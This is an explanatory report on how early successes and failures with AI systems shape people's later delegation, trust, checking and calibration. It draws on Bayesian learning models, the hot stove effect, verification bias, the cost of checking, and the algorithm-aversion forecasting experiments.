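# How first successes and failures shape later delegation to AI

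## What delegation, trust and calibration mean

Delegating to an AI system means letting it decide or act on a task, whether or not anyone checks the result. A doctor delegates when she follows a program's reading of a scan, and so does a programmer who lets a coding agent (a system that edits files and runs commands by itself) work on a project overnight. Most people who delegate do so repeatedly, and they hand over more or less as they see the system succeed and fail. Researchers first studied this in operators of automated industrial machinery, who needed to know when to rely on their tools. People now face the same problem with chatbots and agents in offices, clinics and private life.

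An office manager has a stack of supplier invoices and an AI system that recommends whether to pay or hold each one. She tries it on a single invoice. If it catches a duplicate bill that she would have missed, she will probably give it the next invoice. If it recommends paying a bill she settled last month, she may well do the next one herself. Either way, she has to decide on weak evidence, because a system that is right nine times in ten still fails one new user in ten on the first try.

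The decision to delegate is a different kind of decision from the decision to pay. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call it a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. They take the idea from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who list delegation with rules, routines and other strategies that people often choose in advance to save effort later. A strategy covers many cases, so an early failure that changes the manager's strategy affects far more than one invoice.

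### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that the system will do the task well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice or using its output. The two often go together, but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) stresses that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance. With forty invoices due by five o'clock, the manager may accept every recommendation while doubting many of them. On a quiet day, she may trust the system and still handle the large invoices herself.

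Questionnaires can also mislead, since people may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Lower trust may not mean more checking, despite the usual assumption. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that everyday chatbot users check out of routine, whatever their level of trust. If so, a rise in trust scores is poor evidence that people delegate more, and even weaker evidence that they delegate well.

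Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, or without checking it when a check was worth the effort. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count delegating tasks that the person should have kept, and they add that overreliance is typically unintentional. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole, though she knows enough to act differently. Underreliance means refusing the system's output when the system would have done better than the person.

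Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes as well as how often the system errs. Suppose a wrong payment takes the manager an hour to undo, and a check takes three minutes and always reveals the mistake. If the system errs on 20 invoices in 100, each check saves her twelve minutes on average, so she should keep checking. If it errs on 2 in 100, each check saves just over a minute but takes three, so it isn't careless of her to stop.

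### How the delegated scope widens

The delegated scope is the range of tasks a person hands over, together with the steps the system may take without asking. It can widen by taking in new kinds of task (invoices this month, payroll the next) or by loosening supervision. Supervision loosens in four steps:

- **Advice only.** The system recommends and the manager makes the payment.
- **Action after approval.** The system prepares the payment and shows an approval prompt, a request for her permission before it acts.
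- **Action with spot checks.** The system pays, and she inspects a sample afterwards.
- **Unattended action.** The system pays, and she learns of a mistake when a supplier or the bank complains.

At the advice step, an error does no harm until the manager acts on it. With spot checks, an error goes through unless it falls in her sample. If 20 payments in 100 are wrong and she inspects ten at random, she can expect to find two of the wrong ones, and the other 18 go through. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading is in practice letting the system act unattended, even though the process formally includes an approval step. Not everyone moves through the steps in order. The same person may let the system pay small bills alone and keep an approval prompt for anything over a thousand dollars.

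Research on how to measure reliance deals almost entirely with advice. Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the literature, and all three assume that a person receives a recommendation and makes the final decision. The rest of this section follows that research because it has the clearest concepts, but they have to be extended somewhat to cover an agent that acts.

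### Two senses of calibration

Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. The match can hold on average, or it can hold case by case, and the difference is large. Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 invoices and the manager accepts 80 of its recommendations. On average the match is perfect. Now suppose she picks those 80 at random:

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
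|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| She refuses | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The manager accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so she is no better than chance at choosing which to accept. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate final accuracy in a two-option task by adding the right recommendations a person accepts to the wrong ones they refuse. The manager accepts 64 right recommendations and refuses 4 wrong ones, so she makes 68 correct decisions. She would have made 80 if she had accepted every recommendation.

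The same acceptance rate can lead to very different results. She would make 100 correct decisions if she refused exactly the 20 wrong recommendations, but only 60 if she refused 20 right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through a similar case, with accuracy and acceptance both at two thirds, and finds that final accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. It also shows that this range is widest when the acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, which means that the acceptance rate then reveals least about the quality of the decisions.

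Real users can come close to this situation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw the fullest display, with separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, an overall verdict, and an explanation for each. This group accepted about 74% of the advice on average, almost exactly matching the system's accuracy. But they accepted 77.4% of the correct advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice, and their final accuracy was 66.9%, well below the system's own 75%. If they had accepted advice at random at the same rate, their accuracy would have been about 62%.

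The group that saw only the bare verdict did worse, at 61.8%. The fuller display helped mainly because people accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, and most of it was correct. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls the acceptance rate for correct advice the hit rate and the rate for wrong advice the false alarm rate. These terms come from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish a signal from noise. Case-by-case calibration requires a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate, but the average combines the two into one number.

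Researchers have no agreed test for when acceptance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three in use. Under the first, acceptance is excessive if its rate exceeds the system's accuracy. Under the second, it is excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. The third and strictest test compares how often people accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right alone with how often they accept correct suggestions when they would have been wrong alone. The first two tests do not classify the acceptance of the manager who picks at random as excessive, although she accepted 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations. Applying the third to her would require knowing what she would have decided alone.

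### Three courses over time, and how to tell them apart

As the manager handles more invoices, her behaviour may become calibrated, meaning that she accepts the system's work about as often as its accuracy warrants and concentrates her checks on the invoices where it tends to go wrong. Or a bad start may lead to lasting avoidance, in which she keeps the work to herself long after the system would have served her better. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, in particular after seeing it err. Learning theorists speak of a hot stove effect when pessimism lasts because people have stopped trying. The remaining possibility is habitual acceptance, in which she stops checking after a run of successes and new errors no longer change what she does. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this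 last pattern. It treats checking as a separate act that takes effort, and defines collective overreliance as a population's move from checked to unchecked use. The definition is useful, but a simulation cannot show how often real users follow this pattern.

Acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish delegation, trust and calibration. If a user's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90%, she may have learned that the system is good, or she may have formed a habit. If it falls to zero, she may be avoiding the system, or she may have judged correctly that she does the job better herself. To tell these apart, researchers need to track over time the system's accuracy, the user's own accuracy, and how often she accepts and checks the system's output. The system's accuracy can change when developers replace the model, so a level of reliance that was right for one model may be wrong for the next.

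The user's own accuracy is the hardest to measure. The common method is to have people answer first, show them the advice, and let them answer again. Without a first answer, agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice. If the manager's answer and the system's are both "pay", she may have followed the system or ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore looks at cases where either the person's first answer or the system's advice is right, but not both, and records whether the person switches to the system's answer or keeps their own.

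Say the system is again right on 80 of 100 invoices and the manager, alone, on 70. They agree on 60, of which 55 are right. They disagree on 40, where the system is right 25 times and she is right 15 times. She switches to the system's answer in 10 of the 25 and in 6 of the 15. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, would compute two rates from this:

- reliance on correct advice: 10 / 25 = 40%
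- self-reliance against wrong advice: 9 / 15 = 60%

They also divide the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Here both rates are 40%, so the ratio is 1, which means the manager is not telling good advice from bad. She ends with 55 + 10 + 9 = 74 correct decisions.

The manager did worse than the system alone, which suggests she relied on it too little, but she also gave up six right answers for wrong ones, which most researchers would count as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed this contradiction in published experiments. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they propose measuring reliance only where person and system disagree, and comparing it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If the evidence on each invoice is good enough for the ideal decision-maker to pick the right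 answer every time, that person would switch to the system's answer in 25 of the 40 disagreements and get 95 invoices right. The manager switched in 16, so by this definition she underrelies. If she had chosen those 16 switches perfectly, she would have got 86 right. She therefore missed 21 correct decisions, nine because she relied too little (the reliance loss) and twelve because she switched in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss).

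The split corresponds to the two senses of calibration, and each part needs a different remedy. Telling the manager how accurate the system is may correct how much she relies on it, but reducing the discrimination loss requires closer attention to each invoice. Recalculating the same figures every twenty or fifty tasks would also show whether she is moving toward lasting avoidance or habitual acceptance. In lasting avoidance, her reliance would stay below the ideal level while the system performs well. In habitual acceptance, the false alarm rate would climb as she stops making checks, including worthwhile ones.

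Asking people to answer first every time removes much of the point of delegating, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first answer. When an AI acts unattended, the user gives no first answer. A system that is right on 98 tasks in 100 also leaves only two errors from which to estimate how a user treats errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in controlled studies and tracking how people verify what they read, such as whether they open the sources.

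Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration assumes that someone knows the correct answer and that the user's goals stay the same while she works with the system. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. A storm breaks while he is on that path, which has no trees, and he slips and injures his head. His trust in the correct advice explains little about whether he decided well. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, and an invoice is mostly one. The objection is strong for advice on a career or a quarrel. In those cases, Ibrahim and colleagues would look at outcomes, such as whether the user reached her goal, days or weeks later if necessary, whereas Benk and Sokol would rather judge how she decided.

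Most experiments have not reached the point where these difficulties arise. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and they say researchers have barely explored how reliance develops over time.

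## What theories of learning predict

An office manager who starts handing invoices to an AI system already has some idea of how often it will be right, and each outcome she sees should change that idea a little. Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much. People may not follow the rule, but comparing their reactions with it shows which ones any sensible learner would have and which need further explanation. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless they have a cited source.

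### The size of a sensible reaction

The Beta-Bernoulli rule covers tasks that end in either success or failure, done by a system whose true success rate stays the same. A Bernoulli trial is a single event with two possible results. A beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible the learner finds each success rate between 0 and 1, and the average of the curve is her estimate. After she has seen some outcomes, her new estimate (the posterior mean) is

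posterior mean = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

- p is the success rate she expected before the first task.
- S is the strength of that expectation, expressed as the number of observed tasks that would carry the same weight.
- c is the number of successes she has seen since.
- f is the number of failures she has seen since.

Suppose p is 0.8 and S is 10. The manager then starts as if she had seen eight successes and two failures. A failure on the first invoice lowers her estimate to 8/11, or 0.727, and a success raises it to 9/11, or 0.818. The failure changes her estimate four times as much as the success because she expected a success. A strong reaction to a first error therefore does not prove algorithm aversion.

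S matters as much as p. After a first failure, the same starting expectation falls to 0.533 if S is 2, but only to 0.792 if S is 100. The preprint *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) uses a formula of the same form to combine what people have heard about an assistant's error rate with the errors they see. There, S is the number of observed answers that would carry as much weight as what they have heard, and Trattner's simulations use values between 2 and 30. At the low end, a few weeks of experience far outweigh the vendor's claims.

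Under the rule, the order of outcomes has no lasting effect. If the manager sees one failure and then nine successes, her estimate falls to 0.727 and then rises to 0.85. If she sees the nine successes first, it rises to 0.895 and then falls to 0.85 after the failure. The formula uses only the total numbers of successes and failures, so any order of the ten outcomes gives the same final estimate. Experiments with many rounds of advice can test how closely people follow the rule.

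Lasting order effects therefore need another cause. Giving more weight to recent outcomes would weaken a first impression over time. Suppose the manager moves her estimate a fifth of the way toward each new outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Starting from 0.8, she ends at 0.95 if the failure came first and at 0.78 if it came last, so an early failure has little effect on her final estimate. For it to have a lasting effect, something has to keep her from seeing the later successes.

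### How a bad start lasts

People who stop delegating to an AI miss its later successes. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, a name that fits someone who burns a hand once and then avoids stoves, even cold ones. Learners repeat what has worked, so if an option at first looks worse than it is, they don't try it again and never discover the mistake. Denrell and March show that this produces a bias against risky and novel alternatives, and a new AI system is usually both.

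A user might start with a weak expectation, equal to two imagined successes and one imagined failure, and delegate as long as her estimate of the AI's success rate is at least 0.6. The AI succeeds on 80% of tasks, so she ought to keep using it. If the first task fails, her estimate drops to 2/4 and she stops, which happens to one user in five. If the first task succeeds and the second fails, her estimate is 3/5, just enough to continue, but another failure lowers it to 3/6 and she stops. That sequence has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%, so 23.2% of users have stopped by the third task. The share rises to 31% by the tenth task and about 32% in the long run. Nearly all the stopping happens in the first ten tasks because a single failure lowers the estimate most early on, and users who stop don't get the evidence that would correct their estimate.

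Everyone in this example reasons soundly from the evidence. Her estimate of 0.5 is correct given where she started and the one failure she saw. If she makes a mistake, it is considering only the next task, since a few more trials would take little effort and might reveal a system she could use for years. A firmer starting point would also make her less likely to give up early. With p at 0.8 and S at 10, she would stop at the outset only if her first four attempts all failed, which happens to about one user in 600.

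Many users cut back after a bad start without stopping altogether, say from ten tasks a week to one. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that cutting back in this way still biases beliefs. In its example, an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected value of her overall average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end with an average below zero.

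The bias arises because later payoffs dilute early good luck more than early bad luck. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more with an expected value of zero bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1 and only one more follows, the expected average rises only to −2/3. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so people who cut back on delegating should recover slowly, whereas people who stop should not recover at all.

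Denrell also finds that perfect Bayesian learners, who know that a small sample deserves little weight, show no such bias on average, across all learners and all the options they might meet. But most of them still end up with an estimate below the average for all options (53.4% in one of his examples and 57.7% in another with noisier payoffs). The optimists are fewer, but they have more evidence and hold stronger views, so they offset the pessimists in the average. A survey that counted pessimists instead of averaging estimates would thus find widespread mild pessimism about an AI system, even among people who had processed every outcome correctly.

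The obvious remedy is to react more slowly. If the user with the weak expectation commits to ten tasks before she judges the AI, she gives up only if five or fewer succeed. With an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of that is 3.3%, compared with 31% when she judges after every task. But as Denrell and March point out, slow learners also persist longer with poor alternatives. If the AI succeeded only 40% of the time, she would sit through six failures on average during the trial.

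### How a good start lasts

Too much optimism tends to correct itself, because an optimist keeps delegating and so produces more evidence. Someone who expects 95% success, with an S of 10, from a system that succeeds 60% of the time will lower her estimate to 77.5% after ten typical tasks and 63.2% after a hundred. But this happens only if she sees the outcomes. If an AI system pays the same bill twice, for example, a manager will learn of it only if she checks or somebody later reconciles the accounts.

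In Trattner's model, a person is less likely to check an answer when the assistant seems more reliable or the check takes more effort, and more likely to check when she is more confident in her own ability. His simulated users checked 57% of answers when the assistant occasionally made mistakes, and 16% when it was always right and they had heard that it was. Checking less didn't make their estimates of reliability less accurate, because every answer was followed by a correct explanation that showed whether the assistant was right, which rarely happens in an office.

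Suppose a system errs on 20% of tasks, and a user catches every error in the tasks she checks. If she checks half the tasks, she finds one error for every 10 tasks the system does. If she checks one in 20, she finds one for every 100. If she then counts unchecked tasks as successes, she concludes that the system is 99% reliable, although its real reliability is still 80%.

The two processes can reinforce each other. Suppose the manager works through invoices in batches of 100 and always checks a share equal to two and a half times her current estimate of the error rate. Her initial estimate, 20%, is correct. The expected results are as follows.

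| Batch | Share checked | Errors found | Errors that go through | Error rate she believes in afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Second | 25% | 5 | 15 | 5% |
| Third | 12.5% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 6.25% | 1.25 | 18.75 | 1.25% |

The system has not improved, yet after 400 invoices she thinks it errs about once in 80. The example exaggerates the drift because she forgets earlier batches. With a longer memory, her estimate would drift the same way, but more slowly.

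The result depends on how she counts the unchecked invoices. If she left them out, her estimate would stay near 20%, because she would find 10 errors among the 50 she checked, and she would keep checking about half of every batch. There is some evidence that people instead fill in outcomes they did not see. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) reports three experiments in which people who received no feedback on a trial seemed to remember it as having the outcome they thought most likely. For a user who thinks the AI is right more often than not, that outcome is success. The experiments did not involve AI systems, so applying them to unchecked invoices is an inference.

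The earlier *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) also found that people reconstruct experience from what they know of the task, but their decisions were no worse after selective feedback. Filling gaps with a good guess does little harm, but it becomes dangerous when the guess is too favourable and also leads people to make fewer of the checks that could expose it.

A user who counts only the work they have checked can still misjudge an AI. Denrell proves that a learner who gathers more results after a bad start than after a good one will overestimate the option on average. Swapping the sample sizes in his example changes the bias from −0.141 to +0.141. A manager who inspects ten invoices after an early error but only one after an early success would have the same upward bias. Early failure therefore makes people too pessimistic if they respond by delegating less, while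 people who keep delegating and adjust only how much they check are more likely to be too optimistic.

Finding an error should interrupt the decline in a user's checking, at least for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), several people working with AI agents said they checked more carefully after a visible failure, though the effect appeared short-lived.

### When the truth shows only after someone acts

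In some work, a closer look cannot settle whether the machine was right. A biopsy shows whether a patient had the disease, but if the doctor decides against one, she may never find out. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this situation mathematically. A decision maker supervises a machine over a long series of cases. In each case, she judges for herself whether to act, and the machine gives its recommendation. She does not know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. Her belief is the probability she assigns to its being better.

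She acts when the combined evidence makes it likely enough that the case needs action. If she and the machine disagree, the outcome depends on her belief:

- When her belief is high, she acts whenever the machine recommends it, even against her own judgement, and otherwise does not act.
- When her belief is low, she follows her own judgement and overrides the machine.
- In between, depending on the error rates, she acts either only when both favour action or as soon as one of them does.

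The decision maker compares the machine's recommendation with the truth, and updates her belief about the machine, only when she acts. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

An invented example shows how this can trap a doctor. The better kind of machine flags 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 10% of those who don't. The worse kind flags 70% and 30%, and the doctor, whose errors are independent of the machine's, flags 80% and 20%. One patient in ten needs a biopsy, and she performs one whenever the probability of need is at least 10%. She therefore follows the machine when she believes it is more than 50% likely to be the better kind, and otherwise follows her own judgment.

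Suppose the machine is the better kind and she trusts it. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who need a biopsy and 90 of the 900 who do not. She performs 180 biopsies, and half are unnecessary. Each correct flag multiplies her odds that the machine is better by 90/70, or about 1.3, but each false flag divides them by three, so she becomes less confident that it is better. A worse machine would have flagged 270 of those 900 patients. The 180 false alarms that this machine avoided are strong evidence in its favour, but she learns nothing from them because those patients had no biopsy.

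Once her belief drops below 50%, the doctor follows her own judgement. She performs biopsies on 80 patients who need one and 180 who do not, including some whom the machine did not flag. She finds that it was right about 72 of the 80 and 162 of the 180. Her belief climbs back above 50%, so she follows the machine again, and her belief starts to fall again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if cases that need action are rare enough (below about 33% of all cases, with these figures), this cycle never ends and she keeps overriding a machine that is better than she is.

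The opposite mistake requires a worse machine and a condition that most patients have. Suppose 80% of patients need a treatment so drastic that the doctor acts only if a patient is at least 80% likely to need it. Out of 1,000 patients, a doctor who trusts the worse machine treats 560 it flagged correctly and 60 it flagged wrongly. Nine in ten treatments prove right, so her belief in the machine grows, but she never learns of the 240 patients it missed. If her belief had been below 50%, she would have used her own judgement, seen many of the machine's misses and lost faith in it. Early cases can push her belief to either side of 50%, where it may stay for good, so a lucky start can do permanent harm.

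| | Cases that need action are rare | Cases that need action are common |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is better | She hesitates for ever | She learns the truth |
| The machine is worse | She learns the truth | She may settle on either answer |

With the figures above, the line between rare and common is at about 33% for the better machine and 65% for the worse one.

The model offers an explanation other than algorithm aversion for why experts override good machines. De Véricourt says in an account by ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, that inherent mistrust may not be the only reason, since people may simply fail to learn how to use the machine. The researchers also add mistrust to the model by giving extra weight to the doctor's own judgement. Within a certain range, this mistrust shifts the levels of belief at which she changes her behaviour but leaves the long-run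 pattern the same.

ESMT Berlin's account goes further and warns that consistent overriding reinforces the biased learning, but the proofs only partly support this. A doctor who always follows her own judgement, and compares the machine's recommendation with the truth whenever she acts, learns in the long run which of them is better. If she always obeys the machine, she can become certain that it is better than she is when it is worse, or worse when it is better. Overriding a better machine makes her less accurate on the cases at hand, but it also lets her learn the truth in some of the cases where the machine advised against acting.

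How far these results apply to real work depends on whether three assumptions hold. The first is that she learns the truth only if she acts, but a missed tumour may bring the patient back a year later, and an unpaid supplier will call. The second is that she never acts just to learn, which makes sense for biopsies but not for invoices, where a few extra checks take little effort. The third is that the machine's quality stays fixed, but developers often replace AI models.

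The most fragile assumption is that the doctor ignores all unverified cases. In the first example, the better machine flags 180 patients in 1,000, and the worse one would flag 340. A doctor who merely counted flags would soon know which machine she had. In their 2022 working paper, de Véricourt and Gurkan describe the problem as one of observation, because the doctor sees whether the machine was correct only if she acts. But missing observations alone would not keep an ideal Bayesian learner hesitating forever. The doctor must also neglect evidence she has. People may well do that, but it is built into the model as an assumption rather than tested.

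### When skipping the check makes sense

Checking less over time can also be reasonable, as with the three-minute check that isn't worth making when the system errs on 2 invoices in 100. The value of a check is the error rate times the chance that the check finds an error times the loss it prevents. With a 1% error rate, a 90% chance of detection and a $50 loss, a check is worth $0.45. At a wage of $60 an hour, that pays for 27 seconds, which is less than most people need to read an invoice properly. If the loss were $5,000, the check would be worth $45, enough to pay for 45 minutes.

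This treats a check as something one does or leaves out. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint, works out how long it should last. In his model a worker who searches steadily takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, so the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to repair on the spot, or c minutes if it gets through. Checking pays only if the system's error rate q is above a threshold

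q† = κ / (c − R)

and the best checking time is then κ · ln(q/q†). Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. By his formula a worker should spend nearly 16 minutes checking a draft from a system that errs 20% of the time, and just over 4 minutes if it errs 2% of the time.

As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, the errors that get through stay at 0.85% however good the system is, because the worker uses every improvement to check less. Well-calibrated checking and habitual acceptance can therefore produce the same decline in checks, as records of coding agents might show it, but they can differ in the errors that get through, which stay level for Lijo's ideal worker and nearly doubled in the manager's four batches. The exact formulas depend on how detection improves with time, but under any detection curve, a worker who trusts the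 system too much finishes no later than a well-calibrated one and lets through at least as many errors.

In Lijo's example, underestimating an AI system's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors, provided the true rate is above 8.5%. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes. The comparison assumes that both keep using the system, whereas a user who stops delegating after an early failure loses whatever the system would have saved her.

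Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may behave differently, and they rarely receive a reliable error rate.

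Without one, the user has to check many drafts before she has good reason to stop. Lijo calculates that she would need 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Ten in a row prove very little, since a system that errs on one task in five still produces such a run about 11% of the time.

The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who bears the loss from an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much to delegate and verify according to her own incentives, while her employer judges the results. Even with unbiased beliefs, some workers in the model rationally delegate more and check less than the employer would want. Tiny differences in workers' ability to verify may lead to sharply different behavior. In the invoice example, if only $5 of the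 $50 loss falls on the manager, a check is worth less than three seconds of her time.

The $0.45 also leaves out what the manager learns from a check about future invoices. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 20%. If she has stopped checking, she won't find out until someone complains. If she still checks one invoice in 20 and catches nine in ten of the errors in those invoices, she can expect to find the first error after about 110 invoices, by which time about 20 other errors will have gone through. If she checks one in five, she can expect to find it after about 28 invoices, with about five other errors having gone through.

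## Experiments with one choice after seeing errors

The best-known experiments on whether people keep delegating after seeing an error come from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name. The paper begins with a driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and gets to work twenty minutes late. She will probably go on trusting her own judgement, but if her GPS had suggested the same detour, she might hesitate to follow it again. The researchers expected people to treat forecasting models like the GPS, and to drop a model after seeing it err even if a human forecaster made larger errors.

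### Five studies of a forecasting model

In Study 1, 361 people at a laboratory of the Wharton School played admissions officers for a business school. They read application data on real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each had done on the course and in the job market, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. The researchers divided the participants at random into four conditions:

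- The control group saw no forecasts before making their choice.
- The human group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the student's true percentile after each one.
- The model group saw the model's forecast and the true percentile for 15 students.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and after each one saw the model's forecast as well as the true percentile.

Each participant then chose whether her own forecasts or the model's would determine her pay for all of the next ten students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile paid $1. The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own would have earned $1.38.

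Study 4 repeated this with 354 new people, who chose between the model and a stranger from Study 1. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, in which 410 and 1,036 people recruited online forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one paid one. The human forecasters' average error was nearly twice the model's. Study 2 has no comparison group because all 206 participants were put in the model-and-human condition to vary how they were paid.

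Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters perform (82%) saw the model make the smaller average error. In the four studies with a comparison group, people who had seen the model do better were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast, although in Study 3a that difference could easily be due to chance. The table gives the effect size as a phi coefficient, calculated from the paper's test statistics. Phi is 0 if seeing the model makes no difference to the choice, and 1 if everyone who saw it rejects it and everyone else chooses it.

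| Study | The alternative to the model | Average error, model and human | Phi, all who saw both | Phi, only those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | Oneself | 22.1 and 26.6 percentiles | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3a (airlines) | Oneself | 4.5 and 8.9 ranks | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3b (airlines) | Oneself | 4.3 and 8.3 ranks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4 (students) | A stranger | 22.0 and 26.6 percentiles | 0.23 | 0.15 |

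The effect is smallest in the airline task, where the model had its greatest advantage. A large advantage may partly offset the effect of seeing errors, but the airline studies also ran online and with fewer practice forecasts, which could also explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues say in a footnote that they ran Study 3b, the largest, because similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. Study 3b confirmed the effect.

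In Study 1, 29 of the 90 people in the model-and-human condition did not see the model outperform them. Fifteen forecasts are too few to reveal a small advantage reliably, so these people had an understandable reason to choose their own forecasts.

Many participants still chose the model after seeing it make errors. In Study 3b, 795 people thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

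### What participants learned from the errors

Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own performance, a difference that could be due to chance. The airline studies showed the same pattern. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in algorithms than in humans.

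Study 4 complicates this conclusion. The human forecaster was a stranger, and confidence in the stranger's forecasts fell from 3.11 to 2.79 after participants saw them. Confidence in the model fell only slightly more, from 3.30 to 2.86. People have a lifetime of evidence about their own judgement, so by the Beta-Bernoulli rule fifteen more results should hardly change their confidence in it. The same results should matter more for a new model or a stranger, about whom they know almost nothing. Part of the gap in the other studies may therefore be due to familiarity rather than to whether the forecaster was a human or a machine.

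Participants also began with far too much confidence in both the model and themselves. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model would land within 5 percentiles of the truth 46.5% of the time, and that they themselves would 37% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the true rates were about 18% and 14%. People who had seen the model's performance guessed 28.2% for the model, and people who had seen their own guessed 27.2% for themselves. Seeing errors thus brought both guesses closer to the true rates, though they were still too high.

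In Study 3b, experience lowered participants' expectations of the model and of themselves by about half. The control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to rank 16.7 perfectly themselves. Expectations fell to 15.2 for the model among participants with experience of it, and to 8.4 for themselves among those with experience of forecasting. The model actually ranked 6.0 states perfectly, and participants ranked 2.2. By this measure, participants learned as much from their own errors as from the model's, although their confidence ratings suggest otherwise.

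People seem to have gone wrong in turning their beliefs about accuracy into a choice. Participants in Study 1 who had seen both forecasters estimated, on average, that the model's hit rate was 36.7% and their own was 31.6%, a gap of about five points when the true gap was four. But across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, and they did so more often after seeing the model perform. The averages may hide individuals who rated themselves higher, and participants gave these estimates after choosing, when they may have wanted to justify the choice. Still, better information about accuracy would not by itself have corrected a habit of choosing the human when the two forecasters seemed about equal.

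The choice also depended on people's confidence in themselves. In Study 2, a third of the participants could earn their dollar with any forecast within 20 percentiles, a much easier target. They were no less confident in the model than the others but more confident in themselves, and fewer of them chose the model.

These participants chose once, for all the paid forecasts, whereas an office manager with an AI system can stop delegating on Monday and resume on Thursday. The hot stove effect requires repeated choices, so the design cannot show whether the people who rejected the model would have stayed away from it. A study of insulin dosing found that the pattern can even reverse in repeated use. Participants also could not use the model for only some students, or adjust its forecasts, an option that later experiments added.

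The model was very different from a chatbot. It gave a number without a reason, and it missed the paid target more than eight times in ten. Participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which is a sensible reason to keep relying on a person who makes mistakes. But that ability could not help in Study 1, because nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts.

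### The same mistake from a person and a machine

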